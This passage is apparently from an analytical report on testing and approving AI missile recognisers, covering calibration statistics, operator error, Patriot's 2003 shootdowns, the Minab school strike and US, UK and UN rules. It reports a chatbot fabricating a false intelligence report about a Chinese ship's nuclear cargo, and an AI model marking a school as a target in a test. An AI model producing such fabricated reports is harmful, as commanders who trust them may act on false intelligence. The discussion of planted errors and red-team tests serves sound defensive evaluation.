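Suppose the cut-off is 0.80. The invented cruise missile received 67% for missile, 24% for fighter and 9% for airliner. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives scores of 0.33, 0.76 and 0.91. Only the first two are below the cut-off, so the list is "missile or fighter", and a person has to decide between them. With a cut-off of 0.70, the list would contain only "missile", and the system would report it without a person deciding.

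To prove this, we rank the score for the new object's true class together with the 999 calibration scores. If the new object comes from the same source as the calibration objects, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. The score therefore has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest, in which case it can't be above the cut-off.

This works even with a bad recogniser, but a bad one gets a high cut-off and produces long lists of possible classes. A developer who reports the 1% should also report how many objects receive a single class.

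The 1% error rate is for all the lists together. If half the objects receive a single class and every mistake is among them, 2% of the answers that no person reviews are wrong. The 1% is also an average over the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. With 999 calibration cases, the true error rate for any one cut-off will be between about 0.5% and 1.6% nine times out of ten.

### New angles and rare classes

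The proof assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling new objects in with the calibration cases would make no statistical difference. Suppose that all 999 calibration cases show objects from the nose or the side, and that the enemy then sends missiles along a route where the radar sees them tail-on. If the recogniser gives "missile" a probability below 20% for three in ten of these, their scores exceed the cut-off of 0.80 and their lists omit "missile". The error rate for tail-on missiles is then 30% instead of the guaranteed 1%, and the crew sees no sign of the change.

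A developer with 999 tail-on cases can use them to calculate a new cut-off that restores the guarantee at that angle. The new cut-off will be higher, so the system will refer more objects to a person. In Shaya's experiments, accuracy fell steeply when the angle changed, so developers may need a separate cut-off for each band of angles. Near-duplicates also break the assumption that cases are interchangeable, because 999 images from ten flights are not interchangeable with an image from an eleventh. Statisticians can adjust a cut-off for a known change in the mix of cases, but the defender usually doesn't know in advance what the enemy will change.

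A guarantee for all objects together gives almost no protection to a rare class. In the invented example, a system that never listed "missile" would still meet a 1% target. Developers can fix this by calculating a separate cut-off for each class, using only calibration cases of that class. For a 1% target, this takes at least 99 missile cases, ideally each from a separate flight. With n cases, the method cannot guarantee an error rate below 1/(n + 1) unless it lists the class every time, so a developer with 10 missile cases can guarantee no better than about 9%.

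Harmless objects need a much stricter error target. At 1%, the lists for about 100 of the 9,990 harmless objects could omit the true class. If those lists contained only "missile", the crew would again get about 100 false alarms for 10 missiles. A target of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 harmless calibration cases, but these can be collected from ordinary traffic.

### Detecting unfamiliar objects

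Conformal prediction sometimes produces an empty list, which suggests that the object belongs to none of the known types. But an unfamiliar object may not produce an empty list, because a network can assign very high confidence to something unlike anything in its training data. When measurements lie far outside the usual range, all the class scores can grow in proportion. Multiplying the invented missile's scores by five raises the network's confidence from 67% to 99%. In 2019, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that in a common kind of network, confidence approaches 100% as an input moves further from the training data in almost any direction.

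Developers therefore add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. A typical one measures how far the network's internal values for a new object are from those for the nearest training examples, and blocks the answer if the distance exceeds a limit. The tester sets the limit so that, say, 95% of familiar objects still get an answer, then counts how many unfamiliar objects also get one.

The results depend on how unfamiliar the objects are. OpenOOD, a public benchmark for such detectors updated in 2023, separates new classes that resemble the known ones from new classes that look completely different. In its tests on everyday photographs, detectors do much better on the completely different classes. This is discouraging for air defence because a new cruise missile is likely to resemble an older missile or a small aircraft. If a missile's measurements all matched an airliner's, no detector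 could flag it.

Refusing 5% of familiar objects also creates a lot of work for the crew, who would have to check about 500 of them in the invented example. If five objects belonged to unknown types and the detector caught four, fewer than 1% of its refusals would involve an unknown type. A crew that has checked 100 refusals and found nothing may check the next one less carefully.

### What an operator's check is worth

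Suppose a recogniser's false-alarm rate is 1% and an operator reviews every alarm. If the operator catches 95% of the false alarms, the combined false-alarm rate is 0.05%. If the operator catches only 40%, it is 0.6%. In the invented example, the better operator lets through about five false alarms and the worse one about 60, compared with 10 missiles. The limit calculated earlier was 1 in 10,000 if a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss. Even the better operator exceeds that limit, and meeting it would require catching 99% of the false alarms.

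Operators can also dismiss real alarms. If an operator catches 95% of false alarms but rejects 10% of true ones, the detection rate falls from 99% to 89%. An operator who reviews only alarms also can't recover the 1% of missiles that the recogniser labelled as something else.

An official who is told that a person checks every alarm should therefore ask for measurements of both error rates. A tester can insert recorded false alarms into exercises without telling the crews. By the same calculation as for a recogniser, the crews would have to catch 59 out of 59 to support a catch rate of 95%. The trials should cover many crews and times of day, since results from one alert crew would be weak evidence of how a tired crew performs.

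### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003. The aircraft was at 17,938 feet and had just begun its descent towards its base in Kuwait. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

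The crew had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. They lacked the wider picture of the airspace, which the RAF's board of inquiry thought would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty IFF. The battery could send encrypted IFF queries, but the Tornado did not answer them, probably because of a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for the unencrypted queries that all coalition aircraft used. The same power failure might have prevented the Tornado from answering those too, but the board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

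The board found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew's training had focused on generic threats and included little on identifying false alarms.

The American and British findings differ in emphasis. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF on the aircraft and found that the crew had not been negligent. The RAF's board agreed that the crew had followed their rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes, along with the classification criteria, training, communications and airspace planning.

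On 2 April, near Karbala in Iraq, Patriot units mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. This time, operators in three places looked at the track. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that one battery reported a missile to a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later, a second battery detected the aircraft and also took it for a missile, heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. Each report made the others seem more credible. The command centre ordered two launches, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

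The three matching reports were much weaker evidence than the operators thought, because they came from the same type of equipment observing the same aircraft and reached people who had heard each other's conclusions. Central Command's public summary does not explain how the operators mistook an aircraft for a much faster missile, and the Post's account does not give the time they had to decide.

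The US Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, put these errors in the context of the whole campaign. In 30 days, Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles, and all nine engagements were at least probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period. With about 60 Patriot units in the area, there were potentially millions of occasions for a unit to observe a friendly aircraft.

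Two mistaken engagements in 41,000 sorties is a low false-alarm rate, about 1 in 20,000, but they made up 18% of the 11 engagements by US units. To keep friendly aircraft to 1% of engagements with so few missiles, Patriot and its crews could have fired on no more than about 1 sortie in 450,000.

The board identified three shortfalls. Encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence units shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". And Patriot operated largely automatically, with its operators trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. This seems right, but control alone would not have been enough to save the Tornado's crew. The operators also needed better information and a reason to doubt the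 label.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but that this information never reached operator training. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, traces the crews' errors to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. He adds that the air-defence branch tended to put inexperienced people in key crew positions, and that the Army's own board of inquiry considered Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

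In a later paper quoted by Breaking Defense, Hawley wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew "is a de facto fully automated system". In the earlier calculation, such a crew's catch rate is close to zero. A tester who finds a pattern in a recogniser's false alarms should therefore make sure crews learn about it, and then test whether they catch more of those false alarms.

### Experiments on following advice

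Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice despite evidence that it is reliable. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both in about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the US, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the UK.

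Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten partly or completely obscured aircraft, with either 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn varied whether the recommendation supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether the recommendation was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

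Participants changed their answers after 23% of recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know a little. Participants who got every practice round right switched after about 18% of AI recommendations, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by only about 1.7 percentage points on average.

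Switching is a poor measure of automation bias, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is sensible. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The recommendations were also wrong about half the time, and an official is unlikely to approve a recogniser that errs so often. Officials therefore can't use the experiment to estimate what share of a recogniser's false alarms a trained crew would catch. It does suggest that merely telling operators how well a system has been tested will not do much to adjust their trust in it.

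*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets switched after 14% of recommendations and the comparison group after 23%. The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, but how much the adviser had been tested hardly affected the comparison group.

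Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helped, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. A simpler possible explanation for the lower switching rate is that the cadets were better at the task and so needed less advice. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the comparison group got 52%. The two surveys were also three years apart, and AI chatbots became widespread in that time.

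The closest figure to a catch rate comes from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide. The comparison group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9% of 1,592 trials. Those 1,592 trials apparently include ones in which the AI was right. If the AI was wrong in half of them, its bad advice led to a new error about 18% of the time.

Such a rate may not carry over to a better recogniser. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a recogniser can therefore make its operators worse at catching the errors that remain. A tester should measure the crew's catch rate with the recogniser they will actually use, and with false alarms about as rare as they will be in service.

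The US investigation found that the Aegis system on the *Vincennes* left it to the crew to identify Flight 655. This makes one of Kahn and colleagues' examples of algorithm aversion doubtful, because they write that Aegis correctly identified the flight as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. The investigation did find that the crew disregarded correct altitude data from Aegis.

### The Minab school

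A crew can check a recogniser's answer carefully and still miss an error in the information everyone is using. The US missile strike on the school in Minab appears to be such a case. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) bases this account on former military officials and unnamed people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign.

They told him that the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound was probably on a target list that the US had compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinised. Human reviewers would have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance to the school, but a reviewer with outdated information had little reason to compare them with older images. Reviewers who noticed something odd could have asked for a software comparison, but it is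 unclear whether anyone did.

If this account is right, several people checked the target and none corrected the error, because each relied on the same old description of the site. The usual safeguard of leaving the final decision to a person would not have helped, because an operator who confirms that a missile is aimed at the listed coordinates has not checked what is there now.

The role of AI remains in dispute. In March 2026, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had helped identify the school as a target and whether a person had verified it. When Military Times reported on the case later that month, the lawmakers had received no official explanation. In September, BNT News, the news site of Bulgarian National Television, carried a Czech article that blamed Maven, citing *The Guardian*. The article also reported that a UN commission had found that the attack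 was a war crime. In both versions the information was out of date, but they differ on whether people or software failed to detect this.

Claude Opus 5.5 marked the same school as a target in most of its attempts in Vals AI's test, so Albergotti is too confident in claiming that AI would have been unlikely to make this error. Software that compares old and new images might have detected the walls, but someone would have had to run it on that site.

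Time pressure may have contributed in the wider campaign. BNT News cites a *Financial Times* report that Maven's pace requires operators to approve a target every 3.6 seconds, or 1,000 an hour. US forces hit just over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, so 3.6 seconds can't be the average pace of the strikes, though it may be the system's fastest. Either interval is far too short to check a building's history, so that check has to happen before the target reaches the approval stage.

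### The report about a Chinese ship

In another 2026 case, the error came from a chatbot. According to a CNN report retold by BNT News, US commanders received intelligence that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying material for Iran's nuclear programme, and decided to intercept it. Marines were preparing to board and their escorting fighters were in the air when senior commanders cancelled the operation, minutes before it was to begin. Analysts then examined the original intelligence report and found it entirely false.

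A military analyst asked a chatbot a question using data from a cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intelligence and produced a report about nuclear materials. Another analyst used a second AI tool to reformat the report to the military's standard, and it reached the highest levels of command.

The second tool probably made the error harder to catch, because a properly formatted report looks as if it has been through the usual process. That tool formatted the report but could not check the cargo. The second analyst was not an independent check either if they looked only at the presentation.

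It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, and BNT News does not explain what prompted the cancellation. One of CNN's sources said the incident had almost started a war, but this is that person's judgement of what China would have done. Some Democratic members of Congress have called for an investigation.

A tester can look for such weaknesses by planting errors in the information before it reaches the recogniser or its operators. An exercise might include coordinates for a building that has since changed use, or a report with an invented cargo. The tester then records how many errors the reviewers find and how long they take. Reviewers are more likely to find the errors if every report shows the date and origin of each fact, and at least one person has the original manifest or image and enough time to examine it.

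## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a given use

An official deciding whether to approve a recogniser may have error rates, checks for shortcuts, proofs about small ranges of input and the results of crew exercises. An assurance case connects this evidence to the decision through a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that the recogniser is acceptable for a stated use.

Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument. The claims state what has to be true, and the argument explains why test results support a claim about the system in service. They worry mainly about cases that have claims and evidence but no sound argument connecting them. For example, a developer might claim that a recogniser will find missiles in war and cite 300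 successful trials, without explaining why the enemy's missiles should resemble those in the trials.

### An assurance case for the invented radar

Suppose an air force wants the invented recogniser to alert the crew of an air-defence battery, who will then investigate each alert. The radar tracks 10,000 objects a day and the crew can check about 200 false alarms in that time, so the official allows false alarms on 2% of harmless objects. The official also accepts a miss rate of 10%, because the crew will keep watching as it does now. The top claim is that the recogniser meets both limits throughout its conditions of use and that the crew handles its alarms safely.

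| Supporting claim | Evidence (invented) | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| It misses at most 10% of missiles | 30 missile flights, no misses | All 30 came from the west, and none flew tail-on over hills |
| It raises false alarms on at most 2% of other objects | 300 false alarms on 30,000 tracks | All the tracks date from peacetime |
| It works at every approved altitude, from 30 to 12,000 metres | With the recorded altitude raised to 10,000 metres, it called 12 of the 30 missiles airliners | The evidence contradicts the claim |
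| Crews dismiss at least 85% of false alarms | Crews dismissed 56 of 59 planted false alarms | Nobody measured how many real alarms they dismiss |

Thirty independent flights without a miss are just enough to support the 10% limit with 95% confidence. The crews' result supports a catch rate of at least 87%. Both figures meet their limits, but the top claim fails because of the third row.

The official can reject the system or narrow the claim. Approval could cover only missiles below 1,000 metres, provided that the crew knows this and has another way to watch higher objects. The narrower claim would still require test flights from other directions, and the official would have to either add tail-on flights over hills or exclude hills from the conditions of use. The false-alarm figure supports a claim about peacetime only, so the official should expect more false alarms in war and decide in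 advance how many would be too many.

An assurance case can also make weak evidence look thorough. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although a safety case for the aircraft type had recently been completed. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. An official should ask someone independent of the developer to look for flaws in each step of an assurance case, and should be suspicious if its "gap" column is empty.

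### Three uses of the same recogniser

The same test results can be sufficient for one use of the recogniser and far from sufficient for another. An air force could use the recogniser to sort recorded tracks for intelligence analysts or to alert an operator, or it could let the battery fire at whatever the recogniser classifies as a missile.

| Use | Evidence needed | Does the invented example support it? |
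|---|---|---|
| Sorting recordings or images for analysts | Both error rates on recent recordings, and a list of untested conditions for the analysts | Yes, if the analysts keep everything the recogniser sets aside |
| Alerting an operator | A false-alarm rate the crew can handle, missile trials across the approved conditions, and the crew's own error rates | Partly: as an addition to the existing watch, for low-flying missiles in the conditions tested |
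| Firing without confirmation | A false-alarm limit based on the harm of firing, far more missile trials, red-team tests, safe default labels, and legal review | No: its false-alarm rate is about 100 times too high |

When used for sorting, the recogniser picks out about 110 of 10,000 recordings, which saves analysts a great deal of work. Its mistakes do little harm as long as nobody treats the other 9,890 as confirmed harmless. Spot checks are unlikely to find a missed missile, because if there is one among the 9,890, a random sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including it. A better check is to mix recordings of known missiles into the recogniser's input and count how many it finds.

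As an alerting system, the recogniser would interrupt the crew about once every 13 minutes. An alarm would be a good reason to call headquarters or consult another sensor, but it would not be enough for the crew to fire on their own judgement. Even if the crew caught 95% of the false alarms, the rate of those remaining would exceed the earlier limit of 1 in 10,000, which assumes that a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss.

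If the system fires without confirmation, the recogniser must meet the same limit without the crew's help. To show that a better recogniser meets it, testers would have to run it on at least 30,000 independent harmless tracks without a false alarm.

The answer can change with the surroundings. In the wartime example, where 1,000 of the 10,000 objects are missiles, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate rises to about 1.1%, and the recogniser just meets it. Firing on every alarm would then stop 990 missiles and hit 90 harmless objects. This is worthwhile if those objects are decoys, but if some are airliners, the legal presumption of civilian status should prevent it, even if the cost formula favours firing. The best candidate for firing without confirmation is therefore something like a warship under mass attack in closed airspace, and the official would need evidence that the airspace is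 closed.

### What US rules require

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's *Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Like the Red Cross, the directive counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once someone switches it on. A semi-autonomous system may find, track and identify targets, but an operator has to select the ones it attacks.

The directive therefore treats the three uses differently. It does not cover sorting recordings, because it excludes systems that are not weapons. A battery is semi-autonomous if its operator chooses each target after an alert, and autonomous if it fires without confirmation. Autonomous weapons normally need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

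Much of air defence is exempt from senior review. The exemption covers operator-supervised systems that defend manned bases, ships or vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, as long as their intended targets are equipment and not people. The invented battery could fire without confirmation under this exemption if its operators could stop it. The exemption makes sense because defenders may have only seconds to act, but Patriot was defending against this kind of attack when it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption depends on what the designers intend, so an official should also ask for measurements of how often operators stop a wrong engagement in time.

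Systems exempt from senior review still need testing and legal review. The directive requires realistic tests against adaptive adversaries and tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. It also requires technology that relevant personnel can audit and explain. It sets no maximum error rate. Developers must reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels", which leaves officials to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

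Developmental tests help engineers find and fix problems, whereas operational tests show whether typical users can do their job with the system in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational and live-fire tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. For developmental tests, the department has published the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) and a second guidebook (2025) that covers autonomous systems. The office responsible for developmental testing concedes in the department's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components.

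The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending in July. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI in national security within 120 days, although officials may keep some of them secret.

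People disagree about what the revision should change. *Defining Autonomy*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should explicitly cover software that selects targets and commands other weapons, as well as the drone or missile that delivers the explosive. This would help close a gap, because a recogniser that builds a target list can contribute to a wrong strike even if it never controls a weapon. Just Security's article favours tightening the existing definitions, because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous systems.

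Congress may also write the directive's review process into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that a Senate committee voted in June to do so. Its draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection, and would create a repository of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and neither was certain to pass. The repository would be especially useful for recognisers, because near misses are much more common than shootdowns and so provide more evidence about false alarms.

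### British rules and the legal review of weapons

The British counterpart is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. According to The Cove, version 1.1 of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". These phrases are hard to test. A tester can make them more concrete by recording how long the operator has to decide, what independent information is on the screen, and how many planted errors the operator catches.

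Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit it in some or all circumstances. The article does not prescribe particular tests, and states do not have to publish their reviews or submit them to anyone.

A lawyer conducting this review needs to know whether commanders can direct the weapon at military targets and spare civilians. The lawyer should see the error rates for each condition of use, not just an average accuracy figure, because legality depends on the particular circumstances. For example, a recogniser might be lawful over open sea but unlawful beside an airport.

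Article 36 binds the United Kingdom but not the United States, which has its own requirement for legal reviews in Directive 3000.09. The directive also requires a review when the Pentagon modifies an existing system. Without that rule, an air force could argue that new recognition software in an old battery is not a new weapon.

### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

States have spent more than a decade discussing additional rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that states gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. The experts will also recommend whether it should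 be legally binding.

The result fell short of what many states wanted. In October, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross. *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments at the conference. The convention works by consensus, so any one of them could have blocked a binding mandate. The Red Cross, which wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, called the outcome a missed opportunity, while the UN's disarmament chief called it a significant achievement.

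The legal requirements for approving a recogniser have not changed yet. The existing law of war still applies to autonomous weapons, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out. For a system due to enter service after 2028, an official might reasonably keep fuller records of human control than current rules require, in case new rules require them.

### Whether procurement and testing fit AI

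Two studies from 2026 examine whether existing procedures can produce the evidence an official needs. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced two hypothetical programmes, one for military AI and one for conventional software, through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. For each document or decision required, they checked whether the official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support.

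The guidance was consistent on cybersecurity and on building software in modules. It was weak or absent on managing training data, tracing models, deciding when to retrain, and dealing with performance drift. Supplementary documents filled some of these gaps, but a programme office would have to find and interpret them itself. Lugo and Davis recommend adding a branch for AI to the existing route.

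Their study concerns documents and an imaginary programme, so it does not show how real offices behave. A competent team could manage its training data well without being told to. But the study does show that an official can't assume a programme that followed the main guidance has kept, for example, a record of which flights went into the training set. Without this record, nobody can check the test set for near-duplicates of the training data.

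Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices for AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps, use software tools and remember earlier sessions. They identified eight assumptions behind established testing methods, such as that a system behaves repeatably and that test evidence stays current, and they argue that agents weaken all eight. The review excludes classical machine learning, so its conclusions do not transfer directly to a fixed recogniser that classifies one radar track at a time. They would apply if an armed force connected that recogniser to an agent that chose which sensors to consult and summarised the results for a commander.

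Even a fixed recogniser can pass technical tests without helping its users. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and recommended revising the measures as testing proceeds. Testers should make such revisions between test campaigns, because changing the measure after seeing the results would let a developer choose one the system happened to pass.

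### Who tests independently

A developer has an interest in a favourable result. In the US, each armed service has its own test organisation, and DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, oversees the testing of major programmes and reports to Congress.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered this office cut from 94 staff to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

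The number of programmes under DOT&E oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year, according to a June 2026 GAO report summarised in Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Some programmes were removed for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But DOT&E oversaw only 15 of about 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for new weapons, and staff told GAO that they now covered subjects outside their background. They pointed to a lack of expertise in electronic warfare. This is a particular concern for missile recognition, which enemies try to defeat with jamming and decoys.

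GAO concluded that the cuts increase the chance of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. It did not identify a weapon where this had happened, but such evidence would likely be scarce so soon after the cuts because undocumented faults are hard to count.

Outsiders can also see less than before. By August 2026, the Pentagon had removed DOT&E's reports from public view, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI tools to compile profiles of US weaknesses from them. This is plausible, especially for missile defence, where a list of missed targets would help an attacker. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the public reports help get critical deficiencies fixed, and the law requires DOT&E to publish its annual reports. Removing sensitive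 details would have been less drastic than withdrawing the whole collection, which includes reports that adversaries have had years to copy.

New organisations may also weaken the separation between testing and use. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to prepare a military command for autonomous warfare. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one office is expected to handle both technology development and developmental testing, and a task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. Close contact between testers and users helps find practical problems quickly, but a task force under pressure to deploy a system should not be the only body that decides whether it passed.

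### The case for fielding sooner

Hegseth said in 2025 that the Pentagon meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". In other words, he would accept more faulty purchases so that fewer troops would lack a weapon they need. In September 2026 he again argued that the pace of war was changing faster than the process that supports it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

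Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 on defences against drones applies this reasoning to approvals. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system. Legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once reviewers have the information they need. Where tests indicate a low or manageable risk, officials will issue interim or time-limited approvals while others complete the paperwork.

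Testers can easily overlook the harm from delay. Suppose a base faces ten missiles a month, its crew misses 20% of them, and alerts from a new recogniser would halve the miss rate. Each month of further testing then lets one more missile through. *Defining Autonomy* similarly argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia learns from every engagement in Ukraine, and calls for US forces to experiment with autonomy in training and exercises now.

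The argument for fielding the recogniser early is convincing for alerts and exercises, where people can correct a mistake before it does much harm. It is much weaker for firing without confirmation, because in the peacetime example a battery that fired on every alarm would hit about 100 harmless objects a day. A sensible compromise is to run the recogniser alongside a working battery without showing its answers to the crew. Testers can then collect realistic data immediately, without anyone acting on the recogniser's errors.

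The counter-drone memo also requires officials to use another service's existing test results when commanders face the same threat. That saves time, but a result from a desert base may be weak evidence of how a system will perform at a port. The receiving official should compare the conditions of use before relying on the result.

### The dispute over fully autonomous weapons

In its reply to Vals AI's study, Anthropic, whose model Claude has formed part of Maven, said it does not consider today's frontier systems reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. It had already clashed with the Pentagon over this use. On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon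 then took coercive action against the company. A US appeals court later upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

The Pentagon holds that the armed forces, not a supplier, should decide how to use a lawful tool. The June memorandum supports this by directing agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the military chain of command. Part of this policy has a good practical reason, because a crew could die if a supplier switched off an air-defence system during a raid.

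But whoever has the authority to decide still needs evidence. Whether a weapon is lawful can depend on how reliably it separates military from civilian targets, so someone must measure its errors even when "any lawful use" is permitted. The same memorandum requires the AI that agencies adopt to be reliable and robust, and calls for rigorous testing.

Anthropic's statement is weak evidence about missile recognisers in general, because it gives no error rates and concerns large general-purpose models. A small network that classifies radar tracks may be much more or much less reliable. But an official who wants to use a general-purpose model to select targets needs strong test results of their own to conclude that the model is reliable enough when its developer says it is not.

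### What to retest after a change

Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that has passed senior review needs another senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive does not specify how large a change is substantial, so the approval should list the changes that would suspend it and the tests that would restore it.

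After retraining, the tester should first run the old and new versions on the same recorded tracks, which neither version saw in training. If they disagree on 60 of 30,000 tracks, the tester needs the right answers for only those 60 to find out which version is better. If they agree on all 30,000, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that they disagree on at most 1 in 10,000 tracks of this kind, and so that the new version's false-alarm rate is at most 1 in 10,000 higher than the old one's. The tester can then reuse some of the old evidence, but only for ordinary traffic like that in the recordings.

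The tester should also replay the recorded missile flights and repeat the checks for shortcuts. Most of this can run automatically overnight. The directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming is useful only if retesting is also fast, because developers gain little from retraining a recogniser in a day if retesting it takes a year.

A new sensor needs more live testing. A radar at a different wavelength can measure a different cross section for the same missile, so old recordings no longer represent what the recogniser will receive. The battery can run both radars side by side on ordinary traffic and compare the recogniser's answers. For missiles, the tester has to repeat at least some of the flights, starting with the distances and viewing angles where the two radars differ most. The developer also has to recalibrate the recogniser's stated confidence and any cut-off for referring objects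 to a person.

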